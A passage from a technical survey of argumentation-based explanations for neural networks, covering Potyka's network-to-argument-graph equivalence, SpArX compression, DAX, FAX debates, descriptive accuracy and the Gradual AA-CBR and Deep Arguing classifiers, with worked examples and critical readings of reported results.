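| | after one update | 0.119 | 0.476 |
| | after two updates | 0.119 | 0.420 |

For inputs (1, 0), the hidden unit computes σ(−1 + 2) = 0.731, and the output unit computes σ(−0.5 + 1.5 × 0.731) = 0.645. For (1, 1), they compute σ(−1 + 2 − 3) = 0.119 and σ(−0.5 + 1.5 × 0.119) = 0.420. These are the strengths after two updates, and further updates don't change them. The value of 0.476 after one update is an intermediate result because it comes from the hidden argument's starting strength.

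If an output above 0.5 means "yes", the second input changes the answer from yes to no. In the graph, it does this by attacking the argument that supports the output. The final value of 0.420 is still above the output's starting strength of 0.378, because even a weak supporter raises the output slightly.

### Inputs and other activation functions

Potyka's definition requires strengths between 0 and 1, so it suits binary features and numbers rescaled to that range. To use an age of 50, we would have to rescale it or let input arguments hold any number.

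*SpArX* (Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, 2023) extends the equivalence to other activation functions. If the activation function φ is strictly increasing, and so has an inverse, an argument's starting strength β is φ(b), and the update applies φ to the sum of φ⁻¹(β) and the incoming influences. One such function is the hyperbolic tangent, which gives strengths between −1 and 1. But negative strengths make the terms "attack" and "support" harder to justify. An argument with strength −0.5 that attacks another with weight −2 contributes +1, so the attack strengthens its target. The rejected attackers in the 2005 network had the same effect.

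Ayoobi and colleagues also include ReLU, which turns negative totals into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU has no inverse, so they define one that returns 0 for a strength of 0. With this definition as printed, the graph loses every negative bias. Suppose a ReLU unit has a bias of −1 and receives an input of 1 with weight 2. The network computes 2 − 1 = 1. In the graph, the starting strength is ReLU(−1) = 0, so the update recovers a bias of 0 instead of −1, and the final strength is 2.

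We can easily fix this by starting the unit's argument at 0 and adding an extra argument whose strength is always 1. The arrow from this extra argument to the unit's argument has the bias as its weight, so a negative bias becomes an attack.

Networks with several classes often end with a softmax, which uses all the output totals together to compute the probabilities. Neither version of the equivalence covers softmax, because both compute each argument's strength only from its own total.

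### When the updates do not settle

Feed-forward networks have no cycles, but hand-built argument graphs often do. Two arguments that attack each other with weight −1 and start at 0.5 both settle at about 0.401, since σ(−0.401) is about 0.401. Dung's grounded extension would contain neither argument. The weighted graph also ranks neither above the other, but it shows how strong each remains.

Potyka proves that the updates always settle if W · P is less than 4, where W is the largest absolute weight and P is the largest number of incoming arrows at any argument. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so if no strength changes by more than δ in one update, none can change by more than (W · P/4) · δ in the next. When W · P is below 4, the changes therefore shrink towards zero.

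The limit of 4 is close to the best possible. Potyka describes a graph of six arguments, each with six incoming arrows, including one from itself, with weights of 0.7 and −0.7. Here W · P is 4.2, and after about 100 updates the strengths alternate between two states forever.

The paper also gives a bound on the number of updates needed for an error below ε, ln ε / ln(W · P/4). The bound rises with larger weights and more arrows. For an error below 0.001, it is 10 updates if W · P is 2 and 273 if W · P is 3.9. Potyka misreads the bound, writing that large weights and many arrows make the updates settle faster.

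A continuous version replaces the separate updates with a differential equation, so the strengths change gradually. They converge in the example with six arguments. Nobody had found a graph where they fail to converge or proved that none exists.

### Do the strengths behave like strengths of arguments?

A network might compute numbers that make no sense as strengths of arguments. To test this, Potyka checks 14 properties that researchers had proposed for methods of computing argument strength. They include:

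- **Stability.** An argument without attackers or supporters keeps its starting strength.
- **Monotony.** Adding an attacker or removing a supporter never makes an argument stronger.
- **Reinforcement.** Strengthening an attacker or weakening a supporter never makes an argument stronger.
- **Franklin.** An attacker and a supporter of equal strength cancel out.
- **Duality.** An attack lowers an argument that starts at 0.7 by as much as an equally strong support raises one that starts at 0.3.
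- **Resilience.** A strength can only be 0 or 1 if it started there.
- **Open-mindedness.** Enough strong attackers or supporters can bring any argument as close as we like to 0 or 1.

The network's formula fully satisfies 13 of the 14 properties. It fails open-mindedness only for arguments that start at exactly 0 or 1, because their values cannot change. Two methods designed for argumentation do worse. One lacks open-mindedness altogether, and the other lacks open-mindedness and duality. A third method satisfies all 14.

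The proof only covers graphs in which every support has weight 1 and every attack has weight −1, and trained networks rarely have such weights. The small network above violates the Franklin property. With inputs (1, 1), the hidden argument has an equally strong supporter and attacker, but its strength falls from 0.269 to 0.119 because their weights are 2 and −3. The property holds if we compare strength times weight rather than strength alone. Monotony holds for any weights as long as the strengths lie between 0 and 1, because an attacker can then only subtract from the total.

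### Exact but hard to read

The graph from Potyka's translation performs the same calculation as the network, so it is perfectly faithful but just as large. A network for the mushroom data with 126 inputs, 22 hidden units and one output becomes a graph of 149 arguments with 2,794 attacks and supports, while ANNA's program for the same data has 13 rules. Potyka writes that such networks remain difficult to understand because of their size and density.

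Even the small network, with just four arguments, is puzzling. Its inputs could be "foul smell" and "broad gills", and its output could be "poisonous". We know that a foul smell supports the hidden argument and that broad gills attack it, but the hidden argument makes no claim that someone could agree or disagree with. In the example about Hal, by contrast, Carla could dispute the claim that she has plenty of insulin.

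Even the function that the network computes does not fix the meaning of a hidden argument. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), we can reverse the hidden unit without changing any output. We give it a bias of 1 and weights of −2 and 3, and change the output's bias to 1 and its weight to −1.5. For inputs (1, 0), the hidden unit now gives 0.269 and the output is σ(1 − 1.5 × 0.269) = 0.645, as before.

| | Original graph | Reversed graph |
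|---|---|---|
| First input and hidden argument | supports it | attacks it |
| Second input and hidden argument | attacks it | supports it |
| Hidden argument and output | supports it | attacks it |
| Starting strength of the output | 0.378 | 0.731 |

Both graphs are exact, but they show a reader different debates. A foul smell supports a reason to call the mushroom poisonous in the original graph, but attacks a reason not to in the reversed one. Each input has the same overall effect in both graphs, so the same features favour "poisonous". A network with 22 hidden units has 2²², or about four million, such versions, and training could produce any of them.

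The equivalence seems more useful to people who begin with an argument graph. They can write down the arguments, convert the starting strengths to biases, and adjust the weights with the usual training methods for neural networks. Potyka suggests this for sparse graphs, and Deep Arguing trains a network and an argument graph together. Training doesn't change the wording of the arguments, but it can push a weight below zero, which turns a support into an attack. Someone would then have to check whether the new attack makes sense.

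Researchers working with existing networks have mostly tried to make the graph smaller. SpArX merges units that behave alike before it translates the network, and *ILLC* (2025) tries to make that compression more faithful.

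## Argument graphs that approximate a trained network

An argument graph small enough to read usually leaves out part of the network it explains. The network still makes the predictions, so researchers have to measure how well the graph matches the network. The approach also works for other classifiers. For example, Rago and colleagues describe work that approximates random forests with graphs of attacks and supports.

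### Merging units that behave alike

SpArX makes a network smaller before translating it into an argument graph:

1. It runs the network on a dataset and records the activation of every hidden unit for every example.
2. Within each layer, it groups units with similar activations and merges each group into one unit.
3. It reads the smaller network as a weighted argument graph, using the exact equivalence between the two.

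A merged unit's bias and incoming weights are the averages of those in its group, and its outgoing weights are the sums. Summing works because two units that both have activation h and feed the next unit with weights v₁ and v₂ contribute v₁h + v₂h = (v₁ + v₂)h, the same as one unit with activation h and weight v₁ + v₂.

Ayoobi and colleagues illustrate the method with a network for "exclusive or", whose output should be high when exactly one of two features is present. A version with round numbers has features a and b and four hidden ReLU units:

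- h₁ = ReLU(2a − 2b)
- h₂ = ReLU(3a − 3b)
- h₃ = ReLU(2b − 2a)
- h₄ = ReLU(3b − 3a)

The output is σ(h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃ + 2h₄ − 4). It is 0.982 if exactly one feature is present and 0.018 otherwise.

The first two units are active only for a without b, and the last two only for b without a, so SpArX would merge each pair into one unit. The merged units are ReLU(2.5a − 2.5b) and ReLU(2.5b − 2.5a), each with an outgoing weight of 1 + 2 = 3. In the argument graph, a supports the first hidden argument and attacks the second, while b attacks the first and supports the second. Both hidden arguments support the output. They have a plausible reading as "a without b" and "b without a", and the graph has six attacks and supports instead of twelve.

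Merging all four units would average their incoming weights to zero, so the merged unit would never become active and the output would be 0.018 for every input. The right amount of compression therefore has to be chosen for each network.

The graph's accuracy also depends on the dataset. Two units that respond to different rare odours look identical if no example in it has either odour. SpArX might then merge them, and the resulting graph would be wrong about mushrooms with either odour.

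### Two kinds of unfaithfulness

Ayoobi and colleagues measure input-output unfaithfulness as the sum of the squared differences between the outputs of the original and the compressed network. In the example, the compressed network gives σ(2.5 × 3 − 4) = 0.971 instead of 0.982 for each of the two inputs with one feature. The total over all four inputs is about 0.0003.

Structural unfaithfulness also compares the hidden units. When the input contains a but not b, the original units have activations 2 and 3 and the merged unit has 2.5, so the squared differences sum to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The input with only b adds another 0.5, so the total is about 1.

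A compressed network can have the same outputs as the original and still be structurally unfaithful. If the outgoing weights were all 1.5, the original total for a without b would be 1.5 × 2 + 1.5 × 3 = 7.5, the same as the compressed network's 2.5 × 3. The outputs would then match exactly on all four inputs, but the structural unfaithfulness would still be 1.

SpArX can explain either the whole network or a single prediction. To explain a single prediction, the weights only have to fit well near one input. In the example, changing the first merged unit's outgoing weight from 3 to 3.2 reproduces the total of 8 for a without b, and so the output of 0.982.

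Ayoobi and colleagues compared SpArX with LIME and with HAP, a method that shrinks networks by pruning them, and report that SpArX can be more faithful than existing methods. They did not compare it with SHAP, another popular method, which divides a prediction among the input features. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model, usually a linear one, to the classifier's outputs near the input. SpArX's advantage over LIME isn't surprising, since a compressed network can represent "exclusive or" and a linear model of its two inputs cannot. LIME's model also has no hidden units, so it does not describe the network's structure.

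*ILLC* aims to improve the structural measure by compressing the network one layer at a time. A compressed graph may still need further explanation, such as scores for how much each argument or attack contributes to the output. *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, by Peacock, Mansi and colleagues, studies how SpArX's compression affects such scores.

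### Arguments from chosen layers

*Deep Argumentative Explanations* (Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2020) presents DAX, a method that leaves the network as it is and turns only some of its layers into arguments. DAX explains one prediction at a time. The designer chooses the layers, a rule for telling attacks from supports, a way to compute strengths, and a format that suits the reader.

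The main example is a convolutional network that sorts news articles into four topics. The explanation uses three layers: up to 150 input words, 20 filters that each respond to short phrases, and the predicted topic. Words attack or support filters, and filters attack or support the topic. A word that affects several filters becomes several arguments, because it may support one filter and attack another.

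The strengths come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output and divides it among the units that produced it. Suppose the output for "business" is 3, and two filters with activations 2 and 1 feed it with weights 2 and −1. Their contributions are 4 and −1, so the first filter supports "business" with strength 4 and the second attacks it with strength 1.

The method then divides the first filter's strength among the words. If the filter's activation of 2 came from 2.5 for "shares" and −0.5 for "match", the method multiplies both numbers by 4/2 = 2, so "shares" supports the filter with strength 5 and "match" attacks it with strength 1. The strengths add up at both levels (5 − 1 = 4 and 4 − 1 = 3), a property Albini and colleagues call additive monotonicity. It holds exactly only if the units have no biases, because a bias would contribute to the total without belonging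 to any word. Their formulas leave biases out for simplicity.

One news article produced a graph of 73 arguments. Readers see only the three strongest supporters and attackers of the topic, and can click on a filter to see its words. Each filter appears as a cloud of the phrases from the training texts that activate it most. This partly solves the problem that hidden units contain no claims, but the cloud is an interpretation of the filter and may miss part of what it responds to.

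Albini and colleagues also applied DAX to two other networks. For an image network, they used only supports, so no argument could count against the predicted class. One graph had 1,472,224 arguments, mostly pixels paired with filters, and the display showed 8 of the 512 filters. For a network that predicts reoffending, they added *critical* supports. A unit critically supports a second unit if the second would switch off without the first's contribution. This claim is more specific than "contributes positively" and is easy to check by removing the contribution.

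### What the tests of DAX found

Albini and colleagues argue that explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs need not be similar if the network reaches those outputs in different ways, although people often expect them to be. They tested pairs such as a news article and a version translated into French and back, or an image and a noisy copy. Even when the predicted probability changed by less than 5%, the activations in the chosen middle layer differed by 19% to 41% on average.

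They therefore propose a property called deep-fidelity, which requires similar explanations only when the inner activations are similar too. When they kept only pairs whose activations differed by less than 20%, the average difference between the explanations' strengths fell by between 32% and 56%.

This is a weak test of faithfulness. The strengths are calculated from the activations, so the two should vary together. An explanation that mislabelled every attack as a support and every support as an attack would have the same strengths, so it would score just as well.

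The team also tested the news explanations with 72 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, few of whom knew anything about machine learning.

| Task | Result | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the topic that fits a filter's word cloud | over 97% chose one that the filter strongly supports | – |
| Choose the phrase that fits a filter's word cloud | 65.5% correct | 25% |
| Predict the topic from the strongest supporter and attacker | over 80% correct | 25% |
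| Choose which of two words fits a word cloud better | 85% chose the supporter | 50% |

Participants thought DAX gave more insight into the network than LIME or SHAP did. They also trusted it more than SHAP, but the difference in trust between DAX and LIME was not statistically significant (p = 0.32).

These results show that people could read the explanations and often found them sensible. But the study used only predictions with a confidence above 95%, to avoid blaming the explanations for a poor model, so it can't show whether the explanations help people notice when the network is uncertain. The trust ratings also don't measure how faithful the explanations are to the network, because participants never saw whether it worked as described.

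### Similar sentences as justifications

In *Justifying convolutional neural network with argumentation for explainability*, Oo, Nguyen and Theeramunkong justify predictions with past examples instead of hidden units. A convolutional network predicts the sentiment of a sentence. A separate case-based model finds the most similar labelled sentence and uses that sentence's label as its prediction. If the two predictions match, the similar sentence becomes the justification. For example, "the coffee was cold", labelled negative, might justify a negative prediction for "the soup was cold".

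If the models disagree, a third model decides which to follow. One version uses strict rules that account for how assertive each model is. Another uses assumption-based argumentation and also considers the network's probabilities for all labels and the second or third most similar sentence.

| Model | Accuracy | Network outputs justified |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 87.59% | – |
| With strict rules | 88.32% | 69.95% |
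| With assumption-based argumentation | 88.28% | 74.53% |

The argumentation version justified about 4.6 percentage points more of the network's outputs than the strict rules did, at almost the same accuracy. About a quarter of the outputs still had no justification. The combined system can also overrule the network, so it does more than explain the network's outputs afterwards.

When the two models agree, the network affects the justification only through its label. Suppose another network labelled "the soup was cold" negative because it associates the word "soup" with complaints. The case-based model would still find the sentence about coffee, so the user would see the same justification. That sentence may be a good reason to believe the label, but it doesn't show how the network arrived at it.

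### Two agents that debate an image

Kori, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, train software agents to debate a classifier's output. For each image, a proponent argues for the class that the classifier ranks first, and an opponent argues for the class it ranks second. The method, called FAX, works as follows:

1. The classifier's own feature extractor converts the image into lists of numbers.
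2. Each list is replaced by the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned collection of typical patterns for one class. These patterns are the arguments.
3. The agents take turns to put forward one pattern each, and every agent has its own small classifier that estimates its confidence in the prediction.
4. After an opposing move, an agent treats the new pattern as an attack if it lowers this confidence and as a support otherwise.
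5. The debate ends when the agents agree or when new patterns add too little information.

The exchanges are "free" because the agents can interpret the same pattern differently. Kori and colleagues compare this to a debate about a pizzeria in which one person mentions pineapple on the pizza as an objection and the other takes it as a recommendation.

FAX also trains a surrogate, a simpler classifier that imitates the original one using the codebook patterns. Kori and colleagues report two scores for it. "Completeness" is how often the surrogate, given the patterns from the debate, agrees with the original classifier. "Correctness" is how often the surrogate, given the patterns for the whole image, predicts the true label. They tested FAX on pictures of animal faces and human faces, with classifiers that were trained normally, trained with 10% of the labels switched at random, or left untrained.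 The table shows results for DenseNet-121, one of the two network designs. "Best rival" is the highest completeness among four established methods, including LIME, and "consensus" is the share of debates that ended in agreement.

| Data and training | Classifier accuracy | FAX correctness | FAX completeness | Best rival | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, normal | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
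| Animals, switched labels | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Animals, untrained | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Humans, normal | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Humans, switched labels | 0.61 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Humans, untrained | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

FAX scores much higher on completeness than the methods it is compared with. However, the classifier's own ranking decides which agent argues for which class, so the debate starts with information about the answer. The other methods mostly produce heat maps of important regions, which make no predictions by themselves, so their scores depend on how someone converts the heat maps into predictions.

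A faithful imitation of a bad classifier should be wrong as often as the classifier is, so correctness does not measure faithfulness, although the paper treats it as if it does. With normal training on the animal images, the classifier was right on 96% of the test images and the surrogate, when given the patterns for the whole image, was right on 78%, so they disagreed on at least 18%. The completeness of 0.99 therefore applies only to the patterns from the debate.

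Most debates about the normally trained classifiers in the table ended without agreement. Kori and colleagues conclude that agents reach less consensus about untrained classifiers than about trained ones, but their figures don't always support this. For animals, consensus was 0.26 for the untrained DenseNet and 0.24 for the normally trained one. The patterns also have no names, so a person who sees highlighted parts of a face has to guess what each side means by them. Kori and colleagues leave it to future work with domain experts to give the patterns meanings.

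### Whether a justification is the network's reason

The main objection to all these methods is that a convincing justification may not reflect how the network made its prediction. People can judge whether an explanation makes sense, but they usually cannot see whether it is accurate. A method that aims to convince them may even hide the network's faults, because it can give a sensible justification for a prediction made on a poor basis.

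Albini, Rago and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation*, give the example of a medical system that predicts a high risk of disease and mentions a high value in the patient's blood test in its explanation. The patient changes their diet to lower the value. If the system would have predicted a high risk even with a low value, the diet cannot change the prediction, and the patient may stop trusting a system whose diagnosis was correct. If the patient never finds out, they keep trusting an explanation that misled them.

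One reply is that we can define what an explanation must get right and then test it. Albini and colleagues use the term descriptive accuracy for the match between an explanation and how the model works inside. They distinguish this from fidelity, which usually measures only whether the explanation reproduces the model's outputs. SpArX's two measures reflect a similar distinction. The 2023 paper defines three versions of descriptive accuracy for classifiers that output probabilities:

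- **Naive** accuracy requires, roughly, that the model justifies the presence of each feature in the explanation.
- **Structural** accuracy applies to models with a known internal structure, such as Bayesian networks or chains of classifiers, and compares the explanation with that structure.
- **Dialectical** accuracy is the most demanding version that applies to any such classifier. It draws on the principle from argumentation that supports should strengthen a claim and attacks should weaken it.

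Albini and colleagues prove that LIME and SHAP do not guarantee any of the three properties. Their variants of these methods, adapted to the model's structure, guarantee structural accuracy but can still violate the other two. Their new method, DARX, satisfies all three by construction. In experiments with Bayesian networks and chains of classifiers, LIME, SHAP and the variants often violated the properties. In a user study, people's judgements mostly agreed with dialectical accuracy.

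The definition has to be precise, as a small example shows. Suppose a system predicts high risk if either of two blood values is high, and both are high for this patient. SHAP starts from a patient with two low values and raises them one at a time, in both possible orders. Whichever value rises first changes the prediction, so each gets half the credit. But lowering only one of this patient's values would not change the prediction. SHAP's answer is a reasonable division of credit but useless as advice on which value to lower, so a test of the explanation must specify which of the two it is supposed to provide.

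The 2023 paper cites a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that certain heat-map methods give results that do not depend on the model's parameters. One can test argument graphs for this failure by replacing the network's weights with random ones and seeing whether the explanation changes. The sentence about cold coffee would fail this test whenever the random network gave the same label. DAX would probably pass, because it calculates strengths from the network's activations and weights, but passing only shows that the explanation depends on the network. Testing whether a particular attack or support is real requires changing the unit or feature it refers to and seeing whether the output moves in the predicted direction.

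## Training the network and the argument graph together

ANNA finishes training its autoencoder before it builds the argument graph, so the graph's mistakes don't affect the autoencoder. If the autoencoder ranks a feature too low and the graph misclassifies mushrooms because that feature is missing, the ranking stays the same. SAA-CBR, the image classifier in *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation*, has the same weakness because it trains its object recogniser first.

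*Learning Gradual Argumentation Frameworks using Genetic Algorithms* (Spieler, Potyka and Staab, 2021) describes a similar problem in an older design, which mined rules from data and then passed them to an argumentation program. The two steps were hard to connect, so rule mining often produced too many meaningless rules.

### Strengths instead of verdicts

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. For each weight, the training algorithm works out how much a small change would alter the error, then moves the weight in the direction that reduces it. This fails with the grounded extension, because an argument is either in it or not. A small change to a weight almost never changes which arguments are in the extension, so the error stays the same and the algorithm has no direction in which to move the weight.

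Weighted argument graphs, in which arguments have numerical strengths, avoid this problem. Take ({a}, +) and ({a, c}, −) from the running example, and suppose that the correct prediction for a new case is −. Both past cases start at 0.9, and an argument for − starts at 0.5. The case {a, c} attacks {a} with weight −0.6, and {a} attacks the argument for − with weight −0.8. The strengths are then:

- {a}: 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.36
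- the argument for −: 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.212

If the first attack grows to −0.7, {a} falls to 0.27 and the argument for − rises to 0.284. A slightly stronger attack therefore gives a slightly better answer, and the training algorithm can calculate by how much. If a neural network produced the weight −0.6, the same calculation continues back into the network's own weights. (It stops at any argument whose total is below zero, because its strength stays at 0 after a small change.)

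Spieler and colleagues used this idea to train sparse graphs in which features support or attack intermediate arguments, and these support or attack the classes. A genetic algorithm chose the connections. It trained the weights of each candidate graph and gave the graph a fitness of (1 − λ) × accuracy + λ × the share of possible connections missing from the graph. With λ = 0.1, a graph with 95% accuracy and a tenth of the connections scores 0.945, while a fully connected graph with 97% accuracy scores 0.873. The results were comparable to those of decision trees, but the intermediate arguments were just hidden units relabeled as arguments.

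### Gradual AA-CBR

Gould and Toni use past cases as the arguments instead. In their 2025 system, Gradual AA-CBR, every training example attacks cases with other labels and supports cases with the same label. Each class has a target argument, and the system predicts the class whose argument ends up strongest. It can therefore handle several classes with one graph, without favoring a default class.

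Training adjusts one weight θₖ for each feature and a scale θₛ. Everything else follows from a case's score, which is a weighted sum of its features:

- score: h(x) = Σₖ θₖxₖ
- starting strength: τ(x) = σ(θₛ · h(x))
- degree to which x is at least as exceptional as y: w≽(x, y) = σ(T · (h(x) − h(y)))

T is fixed at 0.05 in the experiments. If x scores 20 points more than y, w≽(x, y) is σ(1) = 0.73 and w≽(y, x) is 0.27. Strict exceptionality, written w≻(x, y), is w≽(x, y) × (1 − w≽(y, x)), or about 0.53 in this example.

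The system implements AA-CBR's condition that no suitable case lies between attacker x and target y by multiplying the attack's weight by 1 − w≻(x, z) · w≻(z, y) for every case z that could block the attack. Cases with nearly equal scores also attack each other, and the system keeps only the stronger of the two attacks between any pair. The new case N attacks each past case y with weight w≽(N, y) − 1, which is close to −1 if y has a much higher score.

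Training treats each example in turn as the new case and adjusts the weights based on the prediction error. The loss also penalizes the rank of the matrix of attacks and supports, which should group the arguments into communities. Since rank is a whole number, it has no useful gradient, so the code presumably uses a smooth substitute.

The new case affects the calculation only through its score h(N), so two patients with the same score always get the same prediction, however different their features are. The graph may contain hundreds of past cases, but the classifier as a whole is one weighted sum and a list of score ranges, such as "high grade if the score is above 3". This follows directly from the formulas, though the 2025 paper doesn't mention it.

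Two design choices also conflict. Gould and Toni require every case to count as more exceptional than the target arguments, and they describe the target arguments by the average of the training data. The score of the average description equals the average of the scores, so unless all training cases have the same score, some must score below the target arguments.

### What Gradual AA-CBR achieved

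Gould and Toni compared the system with a network that has no hidden layer. The mushroom results appear earlier, alongside ANNA's. The other three datasets are for predicting the grade of brain tumours (Glioma), whether breast tumours are malignant, and which of three species an iris belongs to. The last column gives the share of random starting weights from which Gradual AA-CBR learned anything useful.

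| Dataset | Gradual AA-CBR, F1 | Network, F1 | Successful starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glioma | 0.86 | 0.85 | 11% |
| Breast Cancer | 0.94 | 0.98 | 16% |
| Iris | 0.97 | 0.97 | 79% |

For two classes, a network without hidden layers also compares one weighted sum with a cut-off, so the close scores aren't surprising. On Iris, which has three species, a single weighted sum was enough for the system to classify all but one of the 30 test flowers correctly.

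The scores are the best that Gould and Toni observed, and the last column shows how much that matters. Before training, Gradual AA-CBR typically assigns every example to the same class, and training often fails to change this. On Glioma, it takes about nine attempts on average to get one that works. Gould and Toni don't state whether they used validation or test scores to choose the best runs.

In the learned Iris graph, one flower, number 28, strongly attacks many others. Gould and Toni suggest that the system may predict Class 2 by default unless flower 28 is irrelevant to the new flower. A user can see from the graph that flower 28 matters, but would have to look at the feature weights to find out why it is so exceptional.

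### How Deep Arguing builds its graph

Gould and Toni published a successor, Deep Arguing, in May 2026. It keeps the target arguments and the attacks and supports between cases, but it compares the cases with deep neural networks and uses a much smaller graph.

K-means clustering groups the training examples of each class, and the example nearest to each cluster centre becomes a past case in the argument graph. All the experiments used five cases per class, so the graph for Higgs, a dataset of 11 million simulated particle collisions in two classes, contains only ten past cases.

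**Starting strengths.** A network reads each case and outputs its starting strength τ(x), between 0 and 1.

**Exceptions.** Another network turns each case into d numbers, f(x)₁ to f(x)_d. The degree to which x is an exception to y is

w≻(x, y) = ReLU( (1/d) Σₗ [2σ(α(f(x)ₗ − f(y)ₗ)) − 1] ).

Each term is close to 1 if x's number is clearly larger, close to −1 if y's is, and 0 if they are equal. If x is clearly ahead on three of four numbers and behind on one, the average is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. Swapping x and y gives −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0, so two cases can never attack each other. The constant α was at least 85 on every dataset except Glioma. A value this large makes even small differences count almost fully, so the formula is close to a majority vote among the d numbers.

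Majority votes can produce cycles. Suppose three cases have the numbers (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3). The first beats the second on two of the three numbers, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. A partial order cannot contain such a cycle, though Gould and Toni describe exceptionality as a soft partial order. Gradual AA-CBR avoids these cycles because it uses a single score.

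**No case in between.** An attack or support from x to y has the size

min( w≻(x, y), smoothmin_z [1 − min(w≻(x, z), w≻(z, y))] ),

with a minus sign for attacks. If x is an exception to y to degree 0.8, but some z lies between them with degrees 0.7 and 0.6, the size drops to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. For attacks, z ranges over cases with the attacker's label, and for supports over all cases. The smooth minimum of a₁, ..., aₙ is −t ln Σₖ exp(−aₖ/t), with t = 0.025. It stays close to the ordinary minimum but lets the error reach more than one case at a time.

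This replaces Gradual AA-CBR's product, which becomes tiny in a large graph. If 100 possible blockers all have the same score as x and y, each contributes a factor of 0.9375 and the product is about 0.0016, so almost no error passes back through it during training.

**Irrelevant cases.** The new case N attacks each past case y with weight −(1 − w≻(N, y)). The paper omits the minus sign from this formula but gives the weight's range as −1 to 0, so the sign must belong there.

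Each update sets an argument's strength to ReLU(τ + the sum of weight × strength over its attackers and supporters). The number of updates is fixed in advance, from 5 for Glioma to 90 for a chess dataset, because the strengths might never settle in a graph with cycles. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, propose a different way to compute strengths and prove that it settles on some classes of cyclic graphs. With their method, graphs in those classes would not need a fixed limit to stop the strengths from oscillating.

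The class with the strongest target argument wins. (Gould and Toni define strengths as numbers up to 1, but ReLU has no upper limit, so a well-supported argument can exceed 1.)

As described, the program applies the new case's attacks once and then continues with the original starting strengths. This can't be right, because in a graph without cycles the updates would erase every effect of the new case, and all new cases would get the same prediction. The code presumably keeps the lowered strengths as the new starting point.

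### The running example in Deep Arguing

Suppose training has reproduced containment exactly, so that w≻(x, y) is 1 if x has all of y's features and at least one more, and 0 otherwise. All cases start at 1 and both target arguments at 0.5. We can treat the smooth minimum as an ordinary one.

The cases {a} and {b} then support the target argument for + and attack the one for −. The case {a, c} attacks {a} and the target argument for +, and {b, d} supports {b}. None of the new cases below has feature b, so {b} and {b, d} always end at 0.

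| New case | {a} | {a, c} | Target for + | Target for − | Deep Arguing | AA-CBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, d} | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | + | + |
| {a, c, d} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | − | − |
| {a, c} | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | + | − |

In the last row, the new case {a, c} is identical to a past case labelled −, yet the prediction is +. This happens because a case is not an exception to itself, so w≻(N, y) is 0 and the new case attacks its duplicate with full weight. DEAr rules this out by requiring that no example is irrelevant to a new example with the same description.

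Exact duplicates are rare among photographs, but the formula has the same effect on two images when each has the higher value on half of the numbers. A past case can therefore be very similar to the new one and still count as irrelevant, which is odd for a system that explains its predictions by past cases. Treating similar cases as irrelevant may help during training, because it keeps the prediction from being just a vote among the selected cases' labels.

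### What the training rewards

The loss has five terms:

L = L_task + λ_δ L_δ + λ_dag L_dag(A) + λ_sp L_sp(A) + λ′_sp L_sp(A_new)

Here A is the matrix of weights between past cases, and A_new contains the new case's attacks.

- **L_task** is the cross-entropy of the predictions.
- **L_δ** penalises cases that are not exceptions to the target arguments. Since the networks are not limited to weighted sums, they can now satisfy this condition.
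- **L_dag(A) = tr(exp(A ∘ A)) − n** penalises cycles among the n cases. A ∘ A squares every weight, and the trace of the matrix exponential adds up the products of these squares along all closed paths. The term is 0 only if there are no cycles.
- **L_sp(A) = (1/n) Σ |Aᵢⱼ|** favours graphs with few strong arrows.

The penalty on cycles is weak. A cycle of three cases with weights of 1/3, as in the voting example, adds about 0.0007 to L_dag. On eight of the nine datasets, λ_dag was 0.0001 or less, so the penalty for such a cycle added almost nothing to the total loss. Gould and Toni claim that constraints on the graph improve both interpretability and accuracy, but they report no runs without these constraints.

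### Nine datasets

Six of the datasets are tables and three contain images. The plain network has the same feature extractor as Deep Arguing, with an ordinary classification layer on top. The figures are F1 scores in per cent, averaged over the classes and five runs.

| Dataset | Deep Arguing | Plain network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 78.8 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| Bank (marketing calls) | 76.8 | 77.4 | 72.3 |
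| Chess (endgames) | 75.9 | 82.4 | 56.5 |
| Covertype (forests) | 67.1 | 67.3 | 54.2 |
| Glioma (brain tumours) | 82.3 | 81.4 | 82.0 |
| Higgs (particle collisions) | 76.7 | 77.9 | 70.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 84.0 | 82.7 | – |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 96.3 | 93.5 | – |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 84.8 | 81.4 | – |

Deep Arguing is within 1.3 points of the network on five of the six tables, which is a good result for a system that predicts from so few cases. The exception is Chess, which has 18 classes, and perhaps five cases are too few to represent each one. The decision trees did much worse than Deep Arguing on four tables but were within a point of it on Adult and Glioma, so the paper's claim that it "considerably" outperforms them doesn't hold for those two.

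The lead on images is less convincing. Convolutional networks usually reach about 99% on MNIST, and a residual network of the depth used here usually exceeds 90% on CIFAR-10. Gould and Toni trained the plain networks with the settings they had tuned for Deep Arguing, and those settings may not suit the plain networks, whose scores also varied by about five points between runs on the two MNIST datasets. Deep Arguing adds two small networks with three hidden layers each, while the plain network gets a single linear layer, and the extra layers alone might explain the lead.

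On CIFAR-10, Gould and Toni first trained the residual network as an ordinary classifier, then froze it and trained only the small networks with the graph. The features therefore come from a stage separate from the graph's training, as in ANNA, although this stage used the labels.

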